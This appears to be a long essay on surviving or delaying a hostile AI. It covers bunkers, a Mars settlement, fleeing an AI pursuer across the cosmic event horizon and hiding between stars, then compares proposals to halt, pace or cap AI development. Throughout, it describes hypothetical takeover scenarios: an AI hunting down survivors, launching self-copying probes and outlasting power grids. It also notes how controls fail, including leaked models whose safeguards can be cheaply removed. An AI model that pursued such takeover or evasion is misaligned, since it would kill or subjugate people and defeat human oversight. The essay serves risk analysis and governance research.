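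None of this work is mainly about AI, and its advice applies poorly to AI. Having many island refuges helps against a hazard that strikes at random, such as a virus, because it will miss some of them. It helps much less against an AI that could check which islands it had missed and target them one by one. Satellite companies already photograph nearly all of the Earth's land every day, and a model trained on public documents would be able to locate many of the large bunkers.

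A hidden refuge would protect people better than a fortified one. Its builders would have to keep it out of every digital record, including concrete orders and the construction workers' phones. They would also have to get rid of its waste heat without any instrument detecting it. A submarine is easier to hide, but its crew usually runs short of food after about three months.

### When a refuge could still help

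A refuge is much more likely to protect people if the AI isn't looking for survivors. In a local accident, an AI might wreck the power grids and food supply of a large region without any plan to go further. People outside the region, or inside it with their own power and food, could wait until help came. The refuge would serve the same purpose as in an ordinary disaster, and a bunker on Earth would work as well as a settlement on Mars.

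Countries might also use AI to design weapons or choose targets in a war against each other. The weapons could kill billions of people, but the war would probably end when one side surrendered or both ran out of weapons. Governments built many of the existing bunkers for a similar kind of war. A refuge belonging to one of the warring countries would be a target, so a neutral one would be safer. A settlement on Mars would be safer still if neither side's weapons could reach it, but it might starve after the war if it still needed cargo from Earth.

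A third possibility is an AI that takes over the Earth for some limited purpose and doesn't expand beyond it. A self-sufficient settlement on Mars could then last indefinitely. People in bunkers on Earth would be worse off because they would have to come out into a world the AI controlled.

An AI could also destroy civilisation before it could manage without people. Power stations need fuel and repairs, and most grids would probably fail within weeks if nobody ran them. An AI that had killed the workers who maintained its power supply would then stop too. People in a refuge with supplies for five years would only have to stay there until it did. A sufficiently intelligent AI would foresee this and wait until it had robots to do the work, so this case applies mainly to an AI that is dangerous but not very good at planning.

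Nobody knows how likely these cases are. If they made up a fifth of all AI catastrophes that would otherwise kill everyone, and a refuge survived half of them, it would prevent one extinction in ten. That could justify the cost of a good bunker, especially since it would also help against pandemics and asteroids. But the other nine catastrophes would still kill everyone, so having a bunker is a weak reason to go ahead and build the AI.

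### Landry's first-strike argument

Landry thinks a Mars settlement would create a new danger. Posting as flandry19 on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argues that the cultures of the two planets would drift apart, with small differences growing into large ones over hundreds or thousands of years. Because technology develops along with culture, each planet would end up with weapons that the other couldn't track, and each would then have reason to attack first. Landry considers this inevitable and gives a timescale of up to about 1,000 years. He also says he assembled the post quickly and needs to rewrite it.

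Critics doubted every step of this argument. Britain and Australia were once months apart by ship, but Australians never wanted to attack Britain. People on Mars could watch the same news as people on Earth, study on Earth and send weapons inspectors there. Spies could report a secret weapon, and their message would take at most 22 minutes to arrive. One planet might also be so far ahead that it could simply watch the other.

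Landry answered that the old empires held together only while technology changed slowly, and that modern societies are growing more polarised even though they share the same news. The first point has some force, especially if AI speeds up research. An inspection team that arrived every 26 months could find that a whole generation of weapons had been built and replaced since its last visit. Inspectors who lived on the other planet would avoid this problem, as long as their hosts let them see everything.

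The last step, from unknown weapons to a first strike, depends on whether the victim could hit back. In *Colder Wars*, Gwern argues separately that the threat of retaliation will not prevent war in space and that pre-emptive strikes are nearly guaranteed. But with present rockets, an attack would take months to arrive, and the defenders would probably see it and have time to launch their own attack. Critics of Landry disagreed about how much this would help, since one ship could release thousands of warheads and decoys, or a virus to weaken the defenders first. Much faster weapons would also cut the warning time. At a tenth of the speed of light, they would arrive in half an hour to four hours, and half an hour is about how long a nuclear missile takes to fly between the United States and Russia.

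An article in Nautilus reaches the opposite conclusion from Gwern. Space habitats are so fragile that one large hole in a dome could kill thousands of people, so a colony on Mars could not risk starting a war until settlers had made the whole planet habitable. Earth is also vulnerable, because its gravity would speed up any rock aimed at it. The article argues that war would do everyone more harm than good. But the colony's fragility could just as easily tempt people on Earth to strike first, since they would have less to fear from retaliation. Another Nautilus article, inspired by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, argues that spreading into space could raise the chance of human extinction.

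Landry has found a real danger, but his certainty isn't justified. He also assumes that only two civilisations matter. One reader suggested that settlements on the Moon, or around Jupiter and Saturn, could deter an attack by threatening to punish the attacker.

A successful first strike might kill billions of people, but it would leave the attacker's planet inhabited. Humanity would die out only if the victims retaliated or the survivors later met another disaster. In the example with independent risks and resettlement, a second planet stops being worthwhile once the chance of a war that empties both reaches 0.1% a year, the same risk that one planet faced alone. At that rate, the chance of such a war within 1,000 years is 63%. Landry's near-certainty implies a higher rate, so if he were right and the victims always struck back, settling Mars would shorten humanity's expected future.

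## Flight beyond the reach of pursuit

An AI could follow people to Mars or anywhere else in the solar system. People could travel on to other stars and eventually to other galaxies. Whether they would ever be out of reach depends on their speed, their pursuers' speed and, over very long distances, the expansion of space.

### A chase in ordinary space

Suppose a ship leaves Earth at speed *v*, and a pursuer leaves *T* years later at a higher speed *w*. By then the ship is a distance *vT* ahead. The pursuer closes the gap at a rate of *w* − *v*, so it catches the ship *vT*/(*w* − *v*) years after setting out. If the ship flies at half the speed of light and has a 100-year head start, a pursuer at 99% of light speed catches it in about 102 years. If the ship flies at 98% of light speed instead, the same pursuer takes about 9,800 years.

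If space didn't expand, any faster pursuer would eventually catch a fleeing ship. A ship that matched its pursuer's speed would stay ahead only until it stopped.

### The cosmic event horizon

Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that a beam of light leaving Earth now will never get past the galaxies that are now 16.5 billion light years away, because the space ahead of it keeps stretching. This distance is the cosmic event horizon, and nothing sent from here now can ever arrive anywhere beyond it. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the horizon in the same place, at a redshift of about 1.8, which means that light from galaxies there reaches us stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength.

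About 20 billion galaxies lie within the horizon, fewer than 5% of those we can observe. The horizon shrinks by about one light year every year, which puts three more galaxies out of reach on average. It also limits travel toward us, so an AI that set out today from a galaxy 17 billion light years away could never get here.

Gravity holds our galaxy and 54 others together in the Local Group, and the expansion of the universe will never separate them. People who wanted to put the cosmic horizon between themselves and an AI on Earth would therefore have to leave the group.

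### How fast the ship has to be

A ship that keeps a constant speed relative to the galaxies around it always covers the same fraction of the distance that light would. If *D* is 16.5 billion light years and *c* is the speed of light, the ship can eventually get as far as *vD*/*c*. When the pursuer leaves *T* years later, light's remaining reach has shrunk to *D* − *cT*, so the pursuer can get no further than *w*(*D* − *cT*)/*c*. The ship escapes if its own limit is further out, which requires

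*v*/*w* > 1 − *cT*/*D*.

Light can reach a distance of 16.5 billion light years, and that distance shrinks by only 100 light years in 100 years. A ship with a 100-year head start therefore has to match its pursuer's speed to within about six parts in a billion, or about six parts in 100,000 if the head start is a million years.

The expansion of the universe widens the ship's lead. If both fly at the same speed, a pursuer that started 100 years behind is 200 years behind once the distances between galaxies have doubled, and eventually the gap becomes too wide to cross. But the ship has to keep flying until then. The only places the ship can reach but the pursuer can't are in a thin shell at the edge of the ship's range. At close to light speed, a 100-year head start gives a shell 100 light years thick, containing about 300 galaxies across the whole sky.

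| Head start | How much slower than the pursuer the ship can be | Time before a ship as fast as its pursuer can safely stop |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 6 parts in a billion | about 330 billion years |
| 1 million years | 6 parts in 100,000 | about 170 billion years |
| 1 billion years | about 6% | about 50 billion years |

A faster ship could stop sooner. If it travelled at 99% of light speed and its pursuer could manage only 90%, it would be out of reach after about 40 billion years, even without a head start. For comparison, the universe is 13.8 billion years old.

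The condition is an idealisation, because a coasting ship gradually slows relative to the galaxies it passes. According to *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018), a ship launched once at half light speed could eventually travel about 4 billion light years, while one that maintained that speed could travel about 7.7 billion. Stopping to accelerate again every billion years would recover nearly all of the difference. But a ship that spent a century refuelling early in the journey would lose a 100-year head start, unless its pursuers had to stop for as long.

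A fast enough ship could escape any pursuer, since nothing can go faster than light. With a 100-year head start, it would have to fly within six parts in a billion of light speed. Reaching that speed would take the energy from converting about 9,000 tonnes of matter entirely into energy for each tonne of ship. A million-year head start would cut this to about 90 tonnes, but the ship might not survive the trip. Sandberg calculates that at the speed reached with about 11 tonnes of matter per tonne of ship, collisions with the thin gas between stars would heat a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron. A thin metre-long rod could withstand the speed reached with about 95 tonnes. Gas is much thinner between galaxies, but the ship would have to get out of ours first.

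The laws of physics may allow a permanent barrier, but people who start from the same planet as the AI pursuing them have almost no chance of reaching it. People who were already eight billion light years from the AI's starting point could escape at just over half the speed of light, but getting that far would have taken them billions of years.

### Whether the horizon will last

The horizon exists because the expansion of space is accelerating. Cosmologists attribute this acceleration to dark energy, and Ord's figures assume that its density never changes. If dark energy thinned out enough to end the acceleration permanently, the horizon would disappear, and a slightly faster pursuer would once again always catch up.

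There is some evidence that dark energy has been weakening. It comes from combining maps of distant galaxies, made by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), with observations of exploding stars and of radiation left over from the early universe. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) reports that no single dataset is responsible for the result, although its strength depends on which datasets researchers combine. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fits one model to the data and finds a 93.8% probability that dark energy will settle at a negative value, in which case the universe would eventually stop expanding and collapse. That probability depends heavily on the model's assumptions, and in the best-fitting version the value stays positive.

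The evidence for changing dark energy could also be misleading. Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026), in *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, simulated a universe with constant dark energy and unevenly spread matter. One of their 20 imaginary observers inferred changing dark energy, much as DESI did. For now, a barrier that relies on the horizon, like a proof about a machine, holds only if the model behind it is right.

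### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue in *Eternity in six hours* that reaching every galaxy within range would take surprisingly few resources. They considered only machines that known physics allows, and assumed that an advanced civilisation could copy anything found in nature and automate any task. If they are right, the resources needed might not deter an AI from chasing even a few people across the universe.

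In the plan, robots start with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine material for more collectors, which they put into orbit around the Sun. The new collectors power more mining, so the work speeds up, and the robots use up the whole planet in 31 years. Electromagnetic guns then fire probes at other galaxies. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself and a rocket to slow it down on arrival. The machine builds its own collectors from local material and sends copies of itself to the other stars in that galaxy.

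| Probe's speed | Rocket for slowing down | Mass at launch | Probes per galaxy | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 2 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 2 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 40 | 4.1 billion | about 2 hours |

The spare probes allow for collisions with dust. If the self-copying machine weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the fusion launch would take 11,400 years, still very short compared with the journey. Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the plan. Ten times as much coarse dust would make it difficult to get beyond the Local Group.

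People could use the same methods, but people are much harder to transport. Armstrong and Sandberg say that a self-sufficient ship with a human crew would weigh thousands of tonnes. At half light speed, even a 1,000-tonne ship carries as much energy as humanity now uses in 22 years. Carrying fuel for a fusion rocket to slow down would make the ship about 670 times heavier at launch and raise the energy needed to about 15,000 years' worth. By the time people had that much energy to spend, an AI sharing their planet could probably send probes everywhere.

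An AI wouldn't need to know which way the fugitives had gone. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant group could send "police probes" ahead to most of the reachable universe to stop anyone from escaping. Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015), in *Outrunning the law*, similarly expect rival groups either to flee at a large fraction of light speed or to expand in every direction, partly to prevent escapes. An AI might do this without hating the fugitives, if it worried that they would one day build a rival.

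### Who wins a race

In the simplest race Sandberg considers, two groups start from the same place, and the one with more resources wins because it can send the same probes to the same places and give each one more energy. The weaker group could put everything into a few very fast ships, but the stronger group could do the same if it noticed in time.

The fugitives' best hope is a limit on speed. If dust and radiation stop everyone from going above a certain speed, extra resources no longer make a ship faster, and whoever leaves first stays ahead. But the limit might be lower for a ship full of people than for a small, sturdy probe, and a 1% difference would be far more than the probe needs to catch up.

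Pursuers can also wait while they improve their engines and still catch up. Over a billion light years at close to light speed, a ship that is one part in a billion faster makes up for leaving a year later, and one that is 0.1% faster makes up for leaving a million years later.

Pursuers could also spend the time before launch collecting fuel. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with most of a solar system's resources flies 200 light years at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. A poorer rival can reach only 55% of light speed and would take 361 years. If the rival first spreads to nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. It beats the richer group only if it spends between about 7 and 40 years collecting. An AI that let people leave first could overtake them the same way.

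### Hiding instead of running

A slow ship could still get away if the AI didn't know about it. Our galaxy has about 250 billion stars, and people could also live in the space between them. A settlement of 10,000 people using 10 kilowatts each would give off 100 megawatts of heat. From one light year away, that heat would be more than a million times too faint for the James Webb Space Telescope to detect. An AI could build much better telescopes, but it would have an enormous volume to search.

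Leaving unnoticed is harder, though flying slower helps because it takes less energy. Accelerating a ship to 50% of light speed takes about 3,000 times as much energy as accelerating it to 1%. So if the AI isn't already following, a small, slow ship that goes unnoticed is probably safer than a fast one. But the builders would have to hide the whole project from a system that might be running their factories.

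Hiding works badly against an AI that tries to claim every star. Armstrong and Sandberg think that self-copying machines could reach nearly every star in a galaxy within two or three generations. People living between the stars might last longer if they brought enough fuel. The AI could also hide. Ord points out that an expanding civilisation could stay invisible to outsiders by delaying conspicuous activity until the light from that activity could no longer get out of the region the civilisation would eventually settle.

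### Attack and defence between stars

JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that even a civilisation spread across a galaxy would not be safe. Interstellar distances protect people from a nuclear war or an exploding star elsewhere, but self-copying machines and superintelligences can cross them. JordanStone also expects weapons to beat defences in the end, and gives the example that a nuclear attack could destroy a country within an hour, even though countries take centuries to build.

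Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote Forethought's report on lock-in, replied that defence may have the advantage over such distances. To destroy something very far away, an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a tiny target, and the target can keep moving unpredictably. An attacker firing a laser at a space habitat from four light years away sees where the habitat was four years ago, and the beam takes another four years to arrive. If the habitat changed its speed by one metre a second at the start of those eight years, the beam would miss by about 250,000 km.

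This is a good argument about lasers and projectiles that can't steer, but a planet can't dodge, and a probe that can correct its course doesn't need to know in advance where its target will be. The defenders might also get little warning. If a probe leaves from ten light years away at 99% of light speed, the light from its launch arrives only 37 days before it does. Finnveden thinks an advanced civilisation could watch for self-copying machines and destroy them before they built up enough weapons. That may be true of a civilisation with several stars' worth of industry, but is much less likely for a single shipload of fugitives.

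Sandberg adds that people able to turn matter into energy could defend themselves by threatening to destroy everything in their system if anyone invaded, so that the invader would lose more than it gained. This might deter an AI that wanted their resources, but it wouldn't deter one that wanted to get rid of them, because carrying out the threat would kill them too.

Some dangers might leave no defence. Physicists have speculated about vacuum decay, in which space changes to a more stable state and the change spreads at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. Nobody knows whether this is possible. Finnveden is especially concerned about it, but points out that even if the laws of physics allow it, there might be no way to trigger it. If an AI could trigger it, only people beyond the horizon would be safe.

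### The AI on board

The travellers could also build a dangerous AI themselves, and they would struggle to make the trip without advanced machines. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. Even at 99% of light speed, where time on the ship would pass more slowly, the trip would take about 350,000 years for those on board. People might travel as frozen embryos or as minds stored on a computer, but then machines would have to run the ship and raise or revive them on arrival. If those machines had to be about as capable as the AI the travellers were fleeing, they would bring the same danger with them.

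Another commenter on JordanStone's essay suggested sending AI monitors along to stop people from building anything dangerous. That might work, but the travellers would then depend on an AI to guard them, much like people behind a wall that an AI maintains.

Spreading out doesn't solve this problem, because any one settlement could build an AI that attacks the rest. Ord illustrated the trade-off in a comment on the essay. Suppose each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying only itself and a one in a million chance of destroying every planet. Survivors can resettle lost planets, so people die out only if every planet destroys itself in the same century or one planet destroys them all. With one planet, the risk of extinction is about 10% per century. With six, it falls to its minimum of about seven in a million. After that, each new planet adds more risk than it removes, and with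 a million planets the risk is about 63% per century.

Ord's figures are arbitrary, but they show why fugitives might want only a handful of settlements. He also suggests limiting what most settlements can do, for instance by keeping them at a fairly low level of technology. JordanStone would ban interstellar travel until some form of government could prevent such disasters everywhere, but a ban would leave people on Earth with whatever they were trying to escape. JordanStone returns to possible solutions in *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026).

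Groups could try to get out of one another's reach by flying in opposite directions, but speed alone wouldn't stop a signal from catching up. One commenter thought that two groups flying at nearly light speed would separate at almost twice the speed of light, so nothing could cross from one to the other. Another pointed out that speeds don't add up that way. If each group flies at 70% of light speed, each sees the other receding at about 94%. The expansion of space would eventually put them out of each other's reach. But by the same method as the escape condition, a signal sent within about three billion years of their departure could still get from one group to the other, and so could an AI travelling at nearly the speed of light.

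## A legal delay before stronger AI is built or used

A legal delay postpones the point at which people might have to flee from an AI. Governments forbid companies to build stronger AI, or to use it for certain purposes, and researchers use the time to make it safer. The delay doesn't need to last forever. It also has an advantage over a wall or a sealed computer because, until it fails, it only has to withstand humans.

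### When a delay helps

Suppose building superintelligence now would carry a one-time 20% risk of killing everyone. Suppose also that governments halt the work for 20 years, but each year there is a 1% chance that the halt breaks down and somebody builds it. On these illustrative figures, the halt has an 82% chance of lasting the full 20 years.

If researchers use the time to cut the later risk to 5%, and the risk is still the original 20% if the halt breaks down, the total risk is 0.82 × 5% + 0.18 × 20%, or about 7.7%. If nobody uses the time, the total risk stays at 20%, the same as without a halt, and the halt only postpones the danger by about 18 years on average. Those years are still very valuable to the people who live them.

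A halt that broke down could also be more dangerous than no halt, because whoever broke the rules would probably be working in secret and in a hurry.

| Risk if the halt breaks down | Total risk with no halt | With a halt that cuts the later risk to 5% | With a halt that leaves it at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 7.7% | 20% |
| 40% | 20% | 11.4% | 23.6% |
| 100% | 20% | 22.3% | 34.6% |

A halt can therefore be worse than no halt if the time is wasted. If the time is used well, a halt lowers the cumulative hazard unless a breakdown has more than about an 87% chance of killing everyone.

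Similar arithmetic gives a rule for when to stop waiting. Suppose research has cut the risk of catastrophe to 5%, but the risk would be 40% if the halt broke down. If the chance of a breakdown is 1% a year, another year of waiting adds 0.35 percentage points to the risk. Unless research is still cutting the risk by at least that much each year, waiting longer makes an eventual catastrophe more likely. Governments would not know these numbers, so any government that kept a halt going would be guessing at them.

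### Three designs

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Others have proposed more specific rules for delaying AI.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt. They make this proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, outlines a US law that would make companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposes a standing limit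 on systems that are autonomous, general and highly capable all at once. In *Engineering the future*, from Keep the Future Human, he describes what people could build instead.

| | Halt agreement | Amodei's wait | Aguirre's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it buys | Potentially decades | 60 to 90 days per model at first | However long it takes to guarantee safety |
| Who enforces it | A coalition led by the US and China | A US agency | Governments, through chip controls, safety standards and liability |
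| What ends it | The coalition's judgment that the danger has passed | The calendar, unless the agency extends the wait | A guarantee that people can keep control |

### A halt led by the United States and China

Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which engineers count in FLOP, or single operations on numbers. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and could do smaller ones freely. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, which is already over the upper limit. People could keep using models like that, but nobody could train another with that much computation.

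To enforce the limits, the coalition would track AI chips, which come from a few suppliers. It would search for existing chips with the help of sales records, intelligence agencies, electricity data and whistleblowers. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and runs at half capacity, 16 would need about four years to reach the upper limit but only two weeks to reach the lower one. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips would therefore find it hard to break the ban, but could easily do medium-sized training without approval.

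The most controversial part is a ban on research that would make general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues say they would rather not restrict research, but they cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. After three years at that rate, the same 16 chips could do in under two months what would take them four years today. After ten years, a good home computer could do it in about two days.

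Slowing this research isn't enough for a halt that lasts decades. If the ban cut progress to 20% a year, the computing needed would still fall 38-fold in 20 years, and 16 chips could then do the job in under six weeks. So the ban would have to be extremely effective, or governments would have to keep lowering the thresholds until they were inspecting ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so inspectors could interview many of them. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar one would suggest banned work.

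Countries that broke the agreement or refused to join it would first face diplomacy and sanctions, then other efforts to disrupt their projects. The halt has no end date. Conditions for lifting it might include a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, broad agreement about which methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build the AI. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

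They wrote the proposal when they could still hope to stop AI before it automated much AI research. They say that if such systems already exist, governments have to control both the training and the use of AI, which requires more invasive inspections. That problem has become more pressing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). An agreement signed now would probably have to restrict some uses of existing models.

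The agreement also leaves the chips intact so that people can keep running existing AI, so a country that abandoned the agreement could start training at once. If the coalition destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a country that left might need a decade or more to rebuild, but far fewer governments would sign.

### A wait between one model and the next

Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely. His waiting period targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then does the same. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

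Work wouldn't stop during the wait, because the company could still use its older models. Suppose a new model does research twice as fast as the old one. In 90 days the old model does what the new one would have done in 45, so the wait sets the company back 45 days. If the new model were ten times as fast, the setback would be 81 days. The rule therefore delays companies the most when AI is speeding up research the most, which is when people most need a delay.

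In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) found a similar pattern in simulations where agents looked for improvements by testing one idea at a time. The smarter agents chose better ideas, but each test took every agent the same amount of time. In a purely digital setting, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the steps also needed slow outside authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times as fast. However, the agents had no way to cheat.

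The wait applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making a series of small improvements and arguing that none was significant. The agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait, rather than with the one just before it. The agency would still need a good way to measure capability.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the other parts of the plan. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use it internally, and give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The government or licensed testers could block training or release. Capability thresholds would also stop any model that lacked matching gains in safety. These thresholds may matter more than the wait, because the wait ends on schedule even if nobody has learned anything, while the thresholds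 give a company a reason to use the time well.

Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days. The company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei says the extra time helped it find and fix over 18,000 security problems.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days almost worthless. He supposes that six more generations of models would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would add up to a delay of 84 days. By the same count, the legal wait would add up to 12 to 18 months, or less if older models kept working in the meantime. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do.

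In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress a lot. They put the chance that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. If the danger begins at the end of 2027, six 14-day waits would delay it only until March 2028. Six full 90-day waits would delay it until June 2029, and a 20-year halt until the end of 2047.

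But a halt takes longer to arrange. Governments spent about three years negotiating the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and it took nearly two more to come into force. At that pace, an AI treaty would take effect four years too late. One government could impose a waiting period much sooner, which could delay such AI while a treaty is negotiated, even if the delay were too short to solve the problem. The forecast might also be wrong. Just before this update, even the author who expected such AI soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and the authors could revise their estimates again.

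### Limits on what people may build

Aguirre would ban AI systems that are autonomous, general and highly capable all at once, rather than limit the speed of progress. He thinks people can safely allow systems with only one of these properties. For example, an auction-bidding program is autonomous, a small language model is general, and the Go-playing program AlphaGo is extremely capable at one thing. He thinks people can manage systems with two of the properties if they take great care.

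In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre argues that people would give up surprisingly little under this limit, because human scientists with good tools could do most of what people want from AGI. He acknowledges that some cures would come later. The limit would stay until people could build AGI with a guarantee of safety, by which he means a numerical estimate of the chance of failure and a good reason to believe it. He hopes that mathematical proofs will supply some of those reasons. As with seL4, a guarantee based on a proof would hold only if the proof's assumptions about the world were true.

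Autonomy is the hardest of the three to regulate, because anyone can turn a model that only answers questions into an agent by running it in a loop. Aguirre would also allow people to combine several weaker systems into a capable, general one under strict human control, but someone else could combine the same parts without that control. Some existing systems may be close to the limit. Those that translated a 500,000-line program, for example, were fairly autonomous and very capable, and they can do many other things.

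On November 30, 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before going past each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman warned that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

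This proposal is close to Aguirre's view that people should wait for evidence, but the companies would set the limits by agreement, and it leaves open who would punish a company that broke the agreement. It also requires a way to measure a model's ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it had to choose among ten equally likely options. Engineers can measure perplexity easily, but a company could use extra training or better tools to make a model better at carrying out long plans without improving its perplexity.

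### Sacks's case for liability

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, rejects Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry gets rules written to suit itself, usually by making it harder for new companies to compete. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks had said in September that product liability, rather than a system of official approval, should discipline AI companies. He told CBS News that the fear of AI "is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

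Regulatory capture is a danger when the companies that propose the rules have the most to lose from competition. Amodei's plan would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most of it would not apply to a small start-up. But a rival that was catching up would become subject to the rules just as it began to threaten the leading companies, and those companies would have the most expertise to offer whoever decided what counted as the frontier.

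But liability is a poor substitute for a delay. A court can make a company pay only after a disaster, and only until the company goes bankrupt. The threat of a lawsuit gives companies a good reason to avoid a harm that costs $1 billion, but it adds no further deterrent once the harm exceeds everything they own, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation to it. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also says that federal law should set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. That makes the charge of regulatory capture somewhat less convincing, since companies that write rules for their own benefit usually want to stop anyone from adding to them.

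### What wears a delay down

More efficient training undermines any limit on computing, but a delay can also fail because people hide their work. A thousand H100s cost roughly $30 million at 2025 prices and could reach the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in about three weeks. A secret data centre of that size would only reproduce the sort of model that people already have. It would need over six years to use a hundred times as much computing, so inspectors would have a long time to find it, unless secret research had also made training more efficient.

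Governments have hidden much bigger projects. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments did not learn how large it was until a scientist defected in 1989. Chips are easier to track than microbes, but a determined state can keep a secret for years even when others are looking for it.

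Leaks are harder to undo. Aguirre (2025) points out in *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* that AI companies have often released their models openly or lost control of copies. Once outsiders have a model, they can remove its safeguards for very little money, about $200 in server fees for Meta's Llama 2. A leak would also make Amodei's waiting period ineffective. If somebody stole a new model on the day its training ended, the company would have to wait 90 days before using it for research, but the thief could start immediately. A delay on building stronger models would still work after the theft, but only if inspectors could find the thief's computers.

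Rivalry gives everyone a reason to shorten the delay. Parekh reports Amodei's view that the leading US companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that China seldom trails them by more than six to twelve months. If American companies waited 45 to 90 days for each model and nobody else waited, they would lose their lead over China after two to eight models. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone would provide about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both the United States and China without global enforcement would probably provide a couple of years.

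Companies can all want a limit and still refuse to be the first to adopt it. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. Yet Anthropic's own delay is less than a quarter of the shortest delay its chief executive recommends for everybody. That gap is a fair measure of how much rivalry shortens a voluntary delay, and a good reason to prefer a legal one.

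A delay can also end because people grow tired of it. With every quiet year, the danger seems less real and the benefits they are giving up become more obvious. Governments closed a sterile-fly plant for a similar reason, after years without screwworm. Suppose a law lapses unless legislators renew it every five years, and each renewal has a 90% chance of passing. A 20-year halt needs three renewals, which would lower its chance of lasting from 82% to 60%. A law that stays in force until it is repealed would probably do better, because the delay would continue if legislators did nothing. But it would be harder to end once people had learned how to build AI safely.

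### Time to learn or a permanent ban

Aguirre, Amodei, and Scher and colleagues disagree about how much time people need, but they all treat safe superintelligence, or at least safe AGI, as something people might learn to build. Aguirre writes that a cooperative international effort could in principle build AGI and keep humans in charge. For anyone who believes this, the value of a delay depends on the work people do during it. A halt that also drove away alignment researchers, or denied them the models they need to study, could waste most of the extra time.

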